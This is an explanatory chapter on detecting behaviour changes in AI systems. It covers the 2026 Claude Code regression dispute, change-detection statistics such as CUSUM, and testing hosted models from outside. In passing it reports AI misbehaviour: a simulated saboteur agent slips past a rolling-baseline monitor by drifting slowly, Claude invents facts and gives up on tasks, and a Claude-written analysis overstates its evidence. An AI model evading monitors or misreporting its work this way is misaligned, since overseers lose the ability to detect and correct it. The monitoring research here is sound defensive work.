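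A perfect match between the replay and the real flight doesn't prove the explanation right. Suppose the drone that managed 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2 had a motor that delivered only three quarters of its thrust, and there was no wind. RVPLAYER would still estimate the outside push as −0.5, and the replay would still match. But in a what-if run where a gentler setting reduces the intended acceleration to 1.2, the simulator would predict 0.7, while the real drone would reach 0.9. The two explanations differ only in this run, and there is no recording to compare it with. A second flight under other conditions, or an inspection of the motor, could show which explanation is right.

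Replays can also vary because modules run in parallel and their timing shifts slightly. Suppose the unchanged replay crashes seven times out of ten. If the investigator tries 100 changes that have no effect, once each, about 30 will appear to prevent the crash and so look like the cause. Accepting only changes that prevent the crash five times in a row lowers the chance that any of the 100 passes to about one in five. This could take up to 500 replays, or about four hours at half a minute each.

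Access to the software is a more basic obstacle. MAYDAY needs the source code, and RVPLAYER and ROCAS need recording code added to the control software before the accident. FIRA can work from compiled firmware, but it also needs a monitor attached before the flight. The researchers could do all this because ArduPilot, PX4, Apollo and LAV are open source. In the Benavides case, a replay with and without the accelerator pressed might have shown whether the pedal suspended emergency braking, but only Tesla could easily have run one. Outsiders could connect the computer from an identical car to a simulator, but they would need the same software version and camera images realistic enough for the computer to react as it does on the road.

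## Reconstructing an agent's change from partial transcripts

Users of a hosted AI model can't replay an incident as a drone investigator can, because most of the software runs on the provider's servers. They do have the agent's transcripts. In April 2026 a group of engineers used thousands of them to argue that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become much worse since February. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own explanation, which only partly matches theirs.

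### What the users measured

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that her team did consistent, highly complex work and had noticed the decline starting in February. The analysis behind the complaint, Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

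Until 4 March, every reasoning block in these files included readable text. The text was missing from 25% of blocks on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. Each block still carried a signature. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that a signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the user's program sends back so that the model can continue from it. Users can't decrypt a signature, but they can count its characters, and more reasoning makes a longer signature.

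In Vanik's analysis, 7,146 blocks had both reasoning text and a signature, and the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. The analysis therefore used signature length to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. Its figures imply about 0.38 characters of reasoning per signature character, so a signature of 1,560 characters corresponds to about 590 characters of reasoning.

By this estimate, the median block contained about 2,200 characters of reasoning between 30 January and 8 February, 720 in late February, and 560 in the first days of March. After the text disappeared, the median was about 600.

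The agent's actions changed too. Up to 12 February it read 6.6 files for every edit, but between 8 and 23 March it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Vanik also had to interrupt it 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls, up from 0.9. The tool calls were still readable in the transcripts, so these counts do not depend on the signatures. But they measure quality only indirectly, since an agent that already knows the code may need to read less of it.

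### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and says the API was not affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff".

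On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make it cheaper to resume idle sessions. Its servers temporarily cache each conversation so that they don't have to reprocess all of it for every request. The cache would have expired after an hour of idleness anyway, so Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once when the session resumed. Instead it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which probably used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

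On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the models then in use.

The length limit passed weeks of testing because Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow. Engineers found the drop only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which ordinary tests don't include. It passed human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic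 knew about the loss from the lower effort setting but misjudged how much users would mind. Early complaints about it also looked much like the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic clearly announced only the effort change. Claude Code showed users a dialog explaining it, and most kept the new default. But Fortune (2026) reports that many users complained Anthropic had not highlighted the change, and one developer who missed it wrote that they had lost about a day's work. Anthropic did not announce the caching bug because nobody there knew about it.

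Some users suspected that Anthropic had made the effort change to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied any connection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company admitting that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Transcripts can't settle the question, because the change would leave the same record whether it was made to save time or money.

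### The two timelines

| Week beginning | Users' transcripts | Changes by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 reads per edit; about 2,200 characters of reasoning | Release of Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | 5.2 reads per edit | Adaptive thinking becomes the default (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 reads per edit | None acknowledged |
| 23 February | 3.2 reads per edit; about 720 characters | None acknowledged |
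| 2 March | 2.5 reads per edit; about 560 characters | Lower default effort (4 March); reasoning text begins to disappear (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 reads per edit; about 600 characters | Text hidden in every block (12 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 reads per edit | None acknowledged |
| 23 March | 2.0 reads per edit | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 reads per edit; data end on 1 April | None acknowledged |
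| April | No data | Effort restored (7th); bug fixed (10th); length limit (16th to 20th) |

Most of the estimated fall in reasoning happened before the earliest change in Anthropic's account. The dates don't support the conclusion in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) that users' symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. Vanik's transcripts cover four weeks of lower effort, one week of the caching bug and none of the length limit.

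Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had already offered another explanation for February. In his reply to the complaint, he said that hiding the text changed only the display and saved the time needed to produce summaries. He suggested that an analysis of stored transcripts might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. That would not explain February, when the text was still there, or the later estimates, which came from signatures. But the users' data support his claim about the display. The estimated median length of the reasoning was 560 characters just before the text disappeared and 600 afterwards, so hiding the text does not seem to have reduced the reasoning.

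Cherny also pointed to adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February. The model now adjusts how much it reasons on each request instead of working to a fixed budget. Anthropic's evaluations had found that this usually worked better, but the company did not mention the setting in its April account.

A few hours after that reply, Cherny looked at five other transcripts that a dissatisfied user had sent in. He reported in a later comment that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off until Anthropic had investigated.

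Five transcripts that a user chose because they had gone wrong can't show how common the problem was. Another user said the workaround restored the earlier quality but used up the allowance 40% faster, while the user who sent the transcripts still got poor results with it.

Adaptive thinking may not be the whole explanation. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, Vanik wrote shortly before Cherny's first reply that the reasoning had been shallow for a month, even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If he changed those settings only after noticing the decline, adaptive thinking could still have caused the February decline. The dates when he changed his settings would resolve this, but the report doesn't give them.

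### Choosing and checking a proxy

A proxy needs to be checked against the normally hidden quantity in cases where both are visible. Vanik's analysis did this with the 7,146 pairs, but a high correlation leaves three things to check.

The conversion may not work for short blocks. If every signature contains some fixed overhead, multiplying its length by 0.38 makes short reasoning look longer than it was. By Vanik's conversion, the fall from 2,200 to 600 characters of reasoning corresponds to signatures of about 5,800 and 1,600 characters. If 400 characters of each signature were overhead, the real fall would be 78% instead of 73%, so the error would be small and would not favour the users.

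The conversion factor may also change with the model. Anthropic's documentation says that signatures became much longer with the Claude 4 generation and warns users not to interpret them. Vanik's baseline period includes a change of model, since *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) described Opus 4.6 as newly released on 6 February. An analyst should therefore calculate the factor separately for each model. The transcripts contain no pairs to check after 12 March, although Cherny mentioned a setting that restores the summaries. Keeping it on in a few sessions would have allowed the check to continue.

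The third problem is that the analysis measured the median length of a reasoning block, but adaptive thinking can change the number of blocks. It automatically lets the model reason between tool calls as well as before them. If 2,200 characters of reasoning before the work starts are instead spread evenly over four blocks between tool calls, the median falls to 550 characters, almost exactly the figure for early March, although the total amount of reasoning is the same. This would not explain the fall if Claude Code already allowed reasoning between tool calls before 9 February.

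Skipped reasoning has the opposite effect. When the model answers without reasoning, the transcript contains no reasoning block, so that turn is left out of the median. Anthropic's guide to adaptive thinking says that Claude almost always reasons at high effort but may skip reasoning on easier problems at lower settings. If Claude reasoned for 2,000 characters on every turn and then stopped reasoning on half of them, the median block would stay at 2,000 characters while the average per turn fell to 1,000. Adding up the reasoning after each user prompt, and counting zero where there is none, avoids both errors.

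Billing records provide another check, because Anthropic charges for hidden reasoning as output. If Anthropic bills a response as 900 output tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) and the visible answer and tool call account for about 300, the model used about 600 for reasoning.

Even an exact length for the reasoning would not measure its quality. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested whether longer reasoning goes with harder problems in models trained from scratch, and describes the correlation as brittle. Behavioural proxies are therefore useful too, but they must cover the period before the change. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and stops the agent from giving up. It triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but he built it in response to the decline, so the lack of earlier triggers is not evidence that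 the agent didn't use these phrases before. Searching February's transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

### Dating the break

Vanik's report compares the periods before and after 8 March, the first day when more than half of the reasoning blocks lacked text. This choice assumes that the decline coincided with the hiding of the reasoning. It is better to estimate the date of the change from the data.

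A simple method is to try each possible date, calculate the average before and after it, and add up the squared distances of the weekly figures from those averages. The best date is the one with the smallest total. The table applies this to reads per edit from the week of 2 February onwards.

| Break at the start of the week of | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 9 February | 9.5 |
| 16 February | 2.7 |
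| 23 February | 8.1 |
| 2 March | 8.8 |
| 9 March | 11.3 |

The break fits best in mid-February, a week after adaptive thinking became the default and well before the lower effort setting and the hidden text. The week's gap could be a delay in updating the program, or something else could have caused the change.

These figures leave out the week of 26 January, when the ratio was 21.8. The data for that week cover only three days, and including them would move the best date to the start of February, near the release of Opus 4.6. The ratio fell from 21.8 to 6.3 within a supposedly good period, so it probably depends heavily on the type of work. For example, an engineer learning a new part of a program reads a lot of code before editing any. Vanik had expected January to be the baseline, but Claude had deleted most of those logs, so it's hard to know what a normal week looked like.

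### Looking for a control group

Vanik's working habits also changed during the same period. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and agents started by other agents came to make 26% of all requests. Someone supervising ten sessions has less time to give each one careful instructions, and new projects involve different work. These changes could reduce reads per edit and increase interruptions even if the model stayed the same.

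The expansion came about two weeks after the best estimate of the break date, so it can't explain the fall in February, but it may explain part of the further decline in March. The report's figure of 80-fold growth in requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, can't be right. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

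The code the agent works on may also have changed. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked whether agents that added 191,000 lines in a weekend had left a program too tangled for any model to work on well. To separate such effects from a change in Claude Code, an analyst needs a control group of comparable sessions that the suspected change did not reach.

On 7 and 8 March some blocks had readable text and others did not, so Anthropic had accidentally made it possible to compare the signatures of the two groups and see whether hiding the text affected the reasoning. The comparison would be fair if Anthropic had assigned sessions to the new display at random. Vanik's report doesn't make this comparison.

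Other users are a weaker control. Several in the discussion said they had noticed no decline, and many of them split their work into small, closely specified steps. Such work may need less reasoning, or their settings may have been different. If they had run Vanik's scripts on their own transcripts, the two groups' figures could have been compared.

Using fixed tasks keeps the work constant. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes daily runs on the same set of programming tasks. According to a commenter, the tracker showed no problem on 6 April, while the lower effort setting was still in effect. This suggests that the setting did little harm on such tasks, or that any harm was too small to distinguish from daily variation. The tracker provides little evidence about the long sessions in which Vanik found the problem, and a short test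 would not sit idle for an hour, so it would not trigger the caching bug.

An agent's scores from two dates can't be compared reliably if the tasks differ. On 12 April the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat (2026), the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from one answer.

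Vanik could also have created a control by restoring the code to its early February state and giving Claude Code one of the old tasks again. Running the task 20 times with adaptive thinking on and 20 times with it off, at each effort level, would show how much the two settings matter. However, the runs would use Anthropic's current servers, not February's.

### An analysis written by Claude

According to a note in Vanik's report, Claude produced it from his data. Some readers found it odd to use Claude to analyse its own unreliability. Anyone with the transcripts can easily check the counts by rerunning them, but the interpretation is less reliable.

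The report's summary says that hiding the text "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, although its own tables put the start of the decline weeks earlier. It also says that the amount of reasoning began to depend on how busy Anthropic's servers were, because the ratio between the highest and lowest hourly median signatures rose from 2.6 before the text was hidden to 8.8 afterwards. But the highest median comes from only 13 blocks, recorded around 1 a.m., and the next highest from 50. Without those 63 blocks, out of nearly 12,000, the ratio is again 2.6. The estimated reasoning was also 18% shorter on average outside working hours, when it should have been longer if server load were limiting it.

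A person could have made the same mistakes, and Claude had been asked to explain a decline its user was already sure about. At the end of the report, Claude pleads for its ability to think to be restored, but it also admits that it cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is reasoning, so the plea is not evidence of a change.

### What transcripts can still prove

Transcripts provide the strongest evidence when they record the relevant setting directly. Another user examined nearly 120,000 API calls in Claude Code logs from two machines and found that in early March the cache had begun to expire after five minutes instead of an hour. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic confirmed that it had made a change on 6 March, but said that it was deliberate and that a longer cache is not always cheaper. The user didn't need to infer the cache duration from a proxy measure, and the only dispute was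 whether the change was harmful.

By contrast, the reasoning is no longer available even to the person whose agent produced it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna says he opened a log to inspect the agent's reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. He warns against promising anyone an audit trail on this basis. Even readable reasoning can be incomplete. In Anthropic research quoted under Cherny's reply, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

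Transcripts can also disappear. Vanik wrote that Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days by default, so most people who noticed the decline in March no longer had transcripts from January for comparison. The setting is easy to change, but changing it doesn't recover files that are already deleted.

The program is another source of evidence. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and users found its system prompt in the installed files. Someone who keeps each release can compare them to see when an instruction such as the length limit appeared. They can also check whether a reported fix was made. InfoQ reports one user's claim that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit.

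## Setting an alarm for a change in behaviour

Vanik's transcripts suggest that Claude Code's behaviour changed in mid-February, but the complaint did not appear until April. A program tracking the same counts as they came in might have raised an alarm much sooner. Statisticians call this sequential change detection. After each observation, the program either raises an alarm or keeps waiting. The operator must balance the detection delay (the number of observations between the change and the alarm) against the false-alarm interval (the average number between alarms when nothing has changed).

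### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an agent's log marks each action as right or wrong. Normally 5% are wrong, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate rises to 10%. One wrong action means little, because the agent makes one in every 20 anyway. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a rule for accumulating such weak evidence, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Each observation gets a score, the natural logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before:

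wrong action: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = +0.693

right action: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054

The program adds each score to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. About 13 correct actions offset one wrong action. The scores average −0.017 at the normal error rate, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and +0.021 at the higher rate, so the sum climbs.

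The reset is essential. Without it, 10,000 normal actions would take the sum to about −167, and after a change the sum would need about 8,000 more actions to return to zero.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established how quickly any such alarm can work. For long false-alarm intervals, the best achievable delay is approximately

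delay = ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation is the average score after the change, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that CUSUM approaches Lorden's limit as false alarms become rarer, and that a slight variant of it is exactly optimal.

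In the example, each observation after the change adds an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207 nats of evidence. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the delay is 9.21 ÷ 0.0207, or about 446 observations. The agent makes about 45 errors in that time, compared with the usual 22.

The formula is conservative for a change this small. A threshold of 9.21, the logarithm of 10,000, guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 10,000, but the actual interval here is more than 700,000. Lowering the threshold to about 4.9 reduces the interval to roughly 10,000 and the delay to about 200 observations. The formula is still useful for comparing designs. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the false-alarm interval grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore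 adds only about 111 observations to the delay.

Sparse logs lengthen the delay. If the log keeps one action in ten at random, the alarm still needs 446 logged actions, so the agent takes about 4,460 actions before the alarm sounds. Logging more when something looks wrong can reduce this delay. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor in which a cheap AI model scores every answer and an expensive one, the judge, scores a sample. The sampling rate rises from a fixed minimum towards 100% as the evidence approaches the alarm threshold. With a minimum of 10%, the judge scores about a third of answers when the evidence is a quarter of the way to the threshold. In Li's tests, this cost 21 to 28% as much as having the judge score everything, but it took longer to detect a decline.

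### When the size or kind of change is unknown

CUSUM must be designed to detect a rise to a particular error rate, and a wrong guess at that rate can make it perform poorly. The CUSUM in the table is designed for a rise to 10% and has a threshold of 9.21.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Information per observation | Best delay by the formula | Approximate delay of the 10% CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
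| 7% | 0.0038 nats | 2,450 | Alarms only by chance |
| 10% | 0.0207 nats | 446 | 446 |
| 20% | 0.140 nats | 66 | 97 |

The generalised likelihood ratio test doesn't require guessing the new error rate in advance. For every possible starting point of the change, it uses the error rate that best fits the observations since then. If 210 of the last 3,000 actions were wrong (7%), the test gives about 11.3 nats of evidence for a change, while the scores of the CUSUM tuned to 10% add up to −5.3 over the same actions. The test has to store past data, and it needs a higher threshold because trying many explanations makes it more likely that one fits by chance.

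Bayesian methods compute the probability that a change has happened. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, describes a rule by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. The rule assumes that a change is equally likely at each step and raises an alarm when the probability that one has happened passes a fixed level. The calculation is like the filter for lane centring, with "changed" in place of "off". If the size of the change is unknown, the program keeps a probability for each possible new error rate. Bayesian online methods also keep a probability for each possible time since the last change. These probabilities depend on the operator's assumption about how often changes happen, which may be little more than a guess.

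An AI system's text can also change in ways that nobody thought to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat detection as a gambling game. Before each new text arrives, a program bets that the text will differ from older ones in a particular way, such as being shorter. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so growing winnings are evidence of change. The program can revise its bet after every text and still control false alarms.

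The winnings start at zero. For each new text, the program adds a stake of 1 to the winnings, then multiplies them by 1 plus the return on the bet. It raises an alarm when the winnings reach the chosen false-alarm interval. If every bet after a change returned 20%, the winnings would pass 10,000 after 41 texts. The program judges whether a text is unusual by comparing it with a sample collected before monitoring began. The false-alarm guarantee holds strictly only for very large samples, but in the researchers' tests 30 texts were enough.

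They tested the method on clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Programs that learned what to bet on raised the alarm substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. In one version, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the notes, and these showed that clinicians had become less likely to restructure drafts or delete unnecessary content. Rheumatologists also reported that the notes were better structured and had less unnecessary information. The researchers caution that such a question may describe something that only accompanies the real cause.

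### Gradual drift

CUSUM can detect slow drift if it compares new data with a fixed baseline. But a fixed baseline produces false alarms when a system is supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that shared answers to 50 questions. The answers to ten of those questions changed over time. A chart with limits set early in the run repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned. When the limits came from the latest 200 steps, most of these alarms disappeared.

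The moving limits also let a saboteur escape detection. One agent switched from normal answers to a meaningless phrase, which it eventually gave 75% of the time. When it switched over 10 steps, the chart raised an alarm. When it switched over 800 steps, the limits drifted with the agents' behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor has to trade false alarms against missed changes.

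An operator can reduce the problem by using both a rolling baseline and a fixed one. Suppose an agent's error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. If an alarm compares each day with the average of the previous seven, the gap never exceeds 0.4 points, but measured against the original baseline it reaches 5 points after 50 days. The operator can wait to reset the fixed baseline until someone has checked that the change was legitimate.

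### When the users' tasks have changed

An error rate can also rise because users give the agent harder tasks. Suppose an agent fails 2% of easy tasks and 14% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a quarter of the work to two thirds, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 10% even though the agent has not changed.

Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. If the rise had been sudden, a CUSUM set for one false alarm per million tool calls would have taken about 2,300 calls to detect it, which is less than a day's work at his average rate. But he could not have told from the alarm whether the program or his growing number of parallel sessions had caused the rise.

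People's requests to language models change considerably. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) analysed real requests to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and found that the requests differed over time, between user groups and especially between regions. They then trained small models on one set of requests and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons against models trained on requests like those in the test. Large general-purpose models may be less sensitive to such differences.

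Surgeons faced the same difficulty earlier, since one who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them. A risk-adjusted CUSUM scores each case against its own expected failure rate. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, gives the formula. To detect a doubling of the odds of failure, it is

score = ln 2 (only if the case failed) − ln(1 + expected failure rate)

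Success scores −0.131 on a hard task and −0.020 on an easy one, so hard successes count more in the agent's favour. Failure scores +0.562 on a hard task and +0.673 on an easy one. As long as the agent's ability stays the same, the scores average below zero for both kinds of task, so the sum does not tend to rise, whatever the mix of tasks. In simulations in *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016), the risk-adjusted CUSUM detected changes in the rate of adverse events better than the display that hospitals commonly use.

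The adjustment is incomplete because the time between false alarms still depends on the mix of tasks. Wittenberg tested more than 100,000 scenarios based on data from heart operations and found that a different mix of patients could almost double the number of false alarms. The operator should therefore recalculate the threshold when the mix changes. The expected failure rates must also come from information available before the agent starts work, such as the type of task. If the agent rates the difficulty itself, a change in the agent can alter the ratings in a way that hides the change.

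A second monitor that watches only the inputs can help find the cause of a change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If the hospital starts to admit slightly younger patients, the method adjusts to the new mix without raising an alarm. If the predictions get worse while the mix of patients stays the same, the method attributes the problem to a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, which a new microbe could cause.

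Many companies use an AI judge to score their product's answers, and the judge may itself be a hosted model that changes without notice. Li's solution is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that humans have also scored. A change in the product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge instead received a stricter prompt, the monitor did so in 110 of 120 runs. If alarms for the judge and the product occur close together, the rule attributes them to the judge, so a real decline in the product at the same time could go unnoticed for a while.

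### Errors that come in runs

CUSUM can count related observations as independent evidence, for example when an agent misreads a file and makes several wrong edits as a result. In the extreme case where every result appears in the log three times, the sum moves three times as fast as it should. With a threshold of 9.21, the interval between false alarms then falls from more than 700,000 independent results to roughly 1,500.

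*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends looking for changes in how observations depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent normally follows an error with another 40% of the time, and would do so 45% of the time after the change. The second error in a row then scores ln(0.45 ÷ 0.40) = 0.12 instead of 0.69. A simpler option is to count each session as one observation, which loses some information but removes the dependence within sessions.

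Operators can also set the threshold by running the alarm on real data from a period without changes, so that it reflects any dependence in the data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for CUSUM and four other detectors that monitor the quality of long conversations. The main version averages each measure over the last 20 turns, so neighbouring values share 19 turns and are far from independent. The researchers chose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms on unchanged conversations below a set limit, and counted a detection only if the alarm came within 33 turns of the change.

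### Watching many metrics

If an operator watches 100 unrelated metrics, each with a false-alarm interval of 10,000 observations, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 100 observations. A Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the false-alarm allowance among the metrics, so each needs an interval of a million observations. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the interval, so it rises only from 446 observations to about 669.

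A single average over all topics avoids the correction but can hide a local problem. Suppose errors double from 5% to 10% on one of ten topics with equal traffic. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, and by Lorden's formula the alarm takes about 36,000 observations to detect the change. Ten separate alarms with the same total number of false alarms would detect it in about 4,460. In Li's experiments, an alarm that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, however many answers the judge scored, while separate alarms did.

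Checking one metric repeatedly causes false alarms in the same way. Li reports that companies commonly rerun a standard statistical test at the 5% level whenever new data arrive. In streams where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, so continuous monitoring needs a method designed for it, such as CUSUM or the betting approach.

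### Alarms on models and agents at work

Some recent studies apply these alarms within a single answer or task. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tries to detect the token at which a language model starts to make things up. Each token has 33 measurements, such as the model's own probability for it, which together carry an estimated 3.5 nats of information. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best possible delay would be ln(100) ÷ 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best real detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the scores, which used only about 22% of the available information. Even these results required allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens, which would interrupt about 70% of correct 120-token answers if false alarms were independent.

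Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested alarms on 2,823 agent runs. Most of the failures were deliberately introduced. A small program learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, the model's uncertainty and its actions. It runs a separate CUSUM on the prediction errors for each and uses the highest of the three, so that normal readings in two do not hide a problem in the third. The threshold is based on the highest values reached in healthy runs.

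The alarm caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent had received the wrong document. It also needs time to accumulate evidence. It caught only 4.8% of failures in a collection of failed runs from another project, where 61% of runs ended within three steps of the first error. Simple checks were sometimes better. In one test, recalculating the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirming that it had made every required call caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

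The most relevant result for silent changes came from moving the monitor to another model. Dubey calibrated it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, then applied it to agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama, it could again distinguish healthy runs from failures. If a provider replaced the model behind an alias, an alarm like this might well go off, but the operator would not know whether the agent was failing or just behaving differently. Sending the model fixed test questions would help the operator tell which.

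## Testing a hosted model from outside

An alarm that monitors an agent's everyday work can go off because either the model or the tasks changed. A tester can keep the tasks constant by sending the same test input, called a probe, at two different times and comparing the answers, which requires no help from the provider.

Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the tester needs a two-sample test to check whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

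Suppose a tester asks a model to choose a letter from A to E 50 times in March and 50 times in June. The model chooses C 30 times in March and 20 times in June. If it hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the tester can run a permutation test by shuffling the 100 answers, dealing them into two piles of 50 and comparing the number of Cs in each. Over thousands of shuffles, the piles will differ by ten or more Cs about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a change is weak. With 200 answers from each date in the same proportions, a gap as large as the observed one would appear by chance only about once in 10,000 shuffles.

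The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, often 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of answers.

### An early study and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. To measure ordinary variation, the researchers also ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions. Between 3% and 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

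*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had lost ability and argued that only its behaviour had changed. The June model wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the study counted every such program as a failure. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

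The dispute over prime numbers is less clear-cut. The first version of the test contained only primes. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. But the fall from 84% to 51% comes from a revised test with 500 numbers of each kind, so the choice of primes alone doesn't explain it.

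The critics' composite numbers were also harder. They had no factor below 30, whereas about 95% of composites in the range both sides used have one. The March model could probably spot an easy composite but not a hard one. The June model mostly skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It might still have done the working if the prompt had been worded differently, but testing that would take more than a single fixed probe.

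### Comparing sampled text

Chen and colleagues could score their probes only where they knew the right answer or what a proper response looked like. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, so any prompt will do. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and a reference sample either from the same endpoint at an earlier date or from a copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates

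average matches within the first sample + average matches within the second − 2 × average matches between the samples

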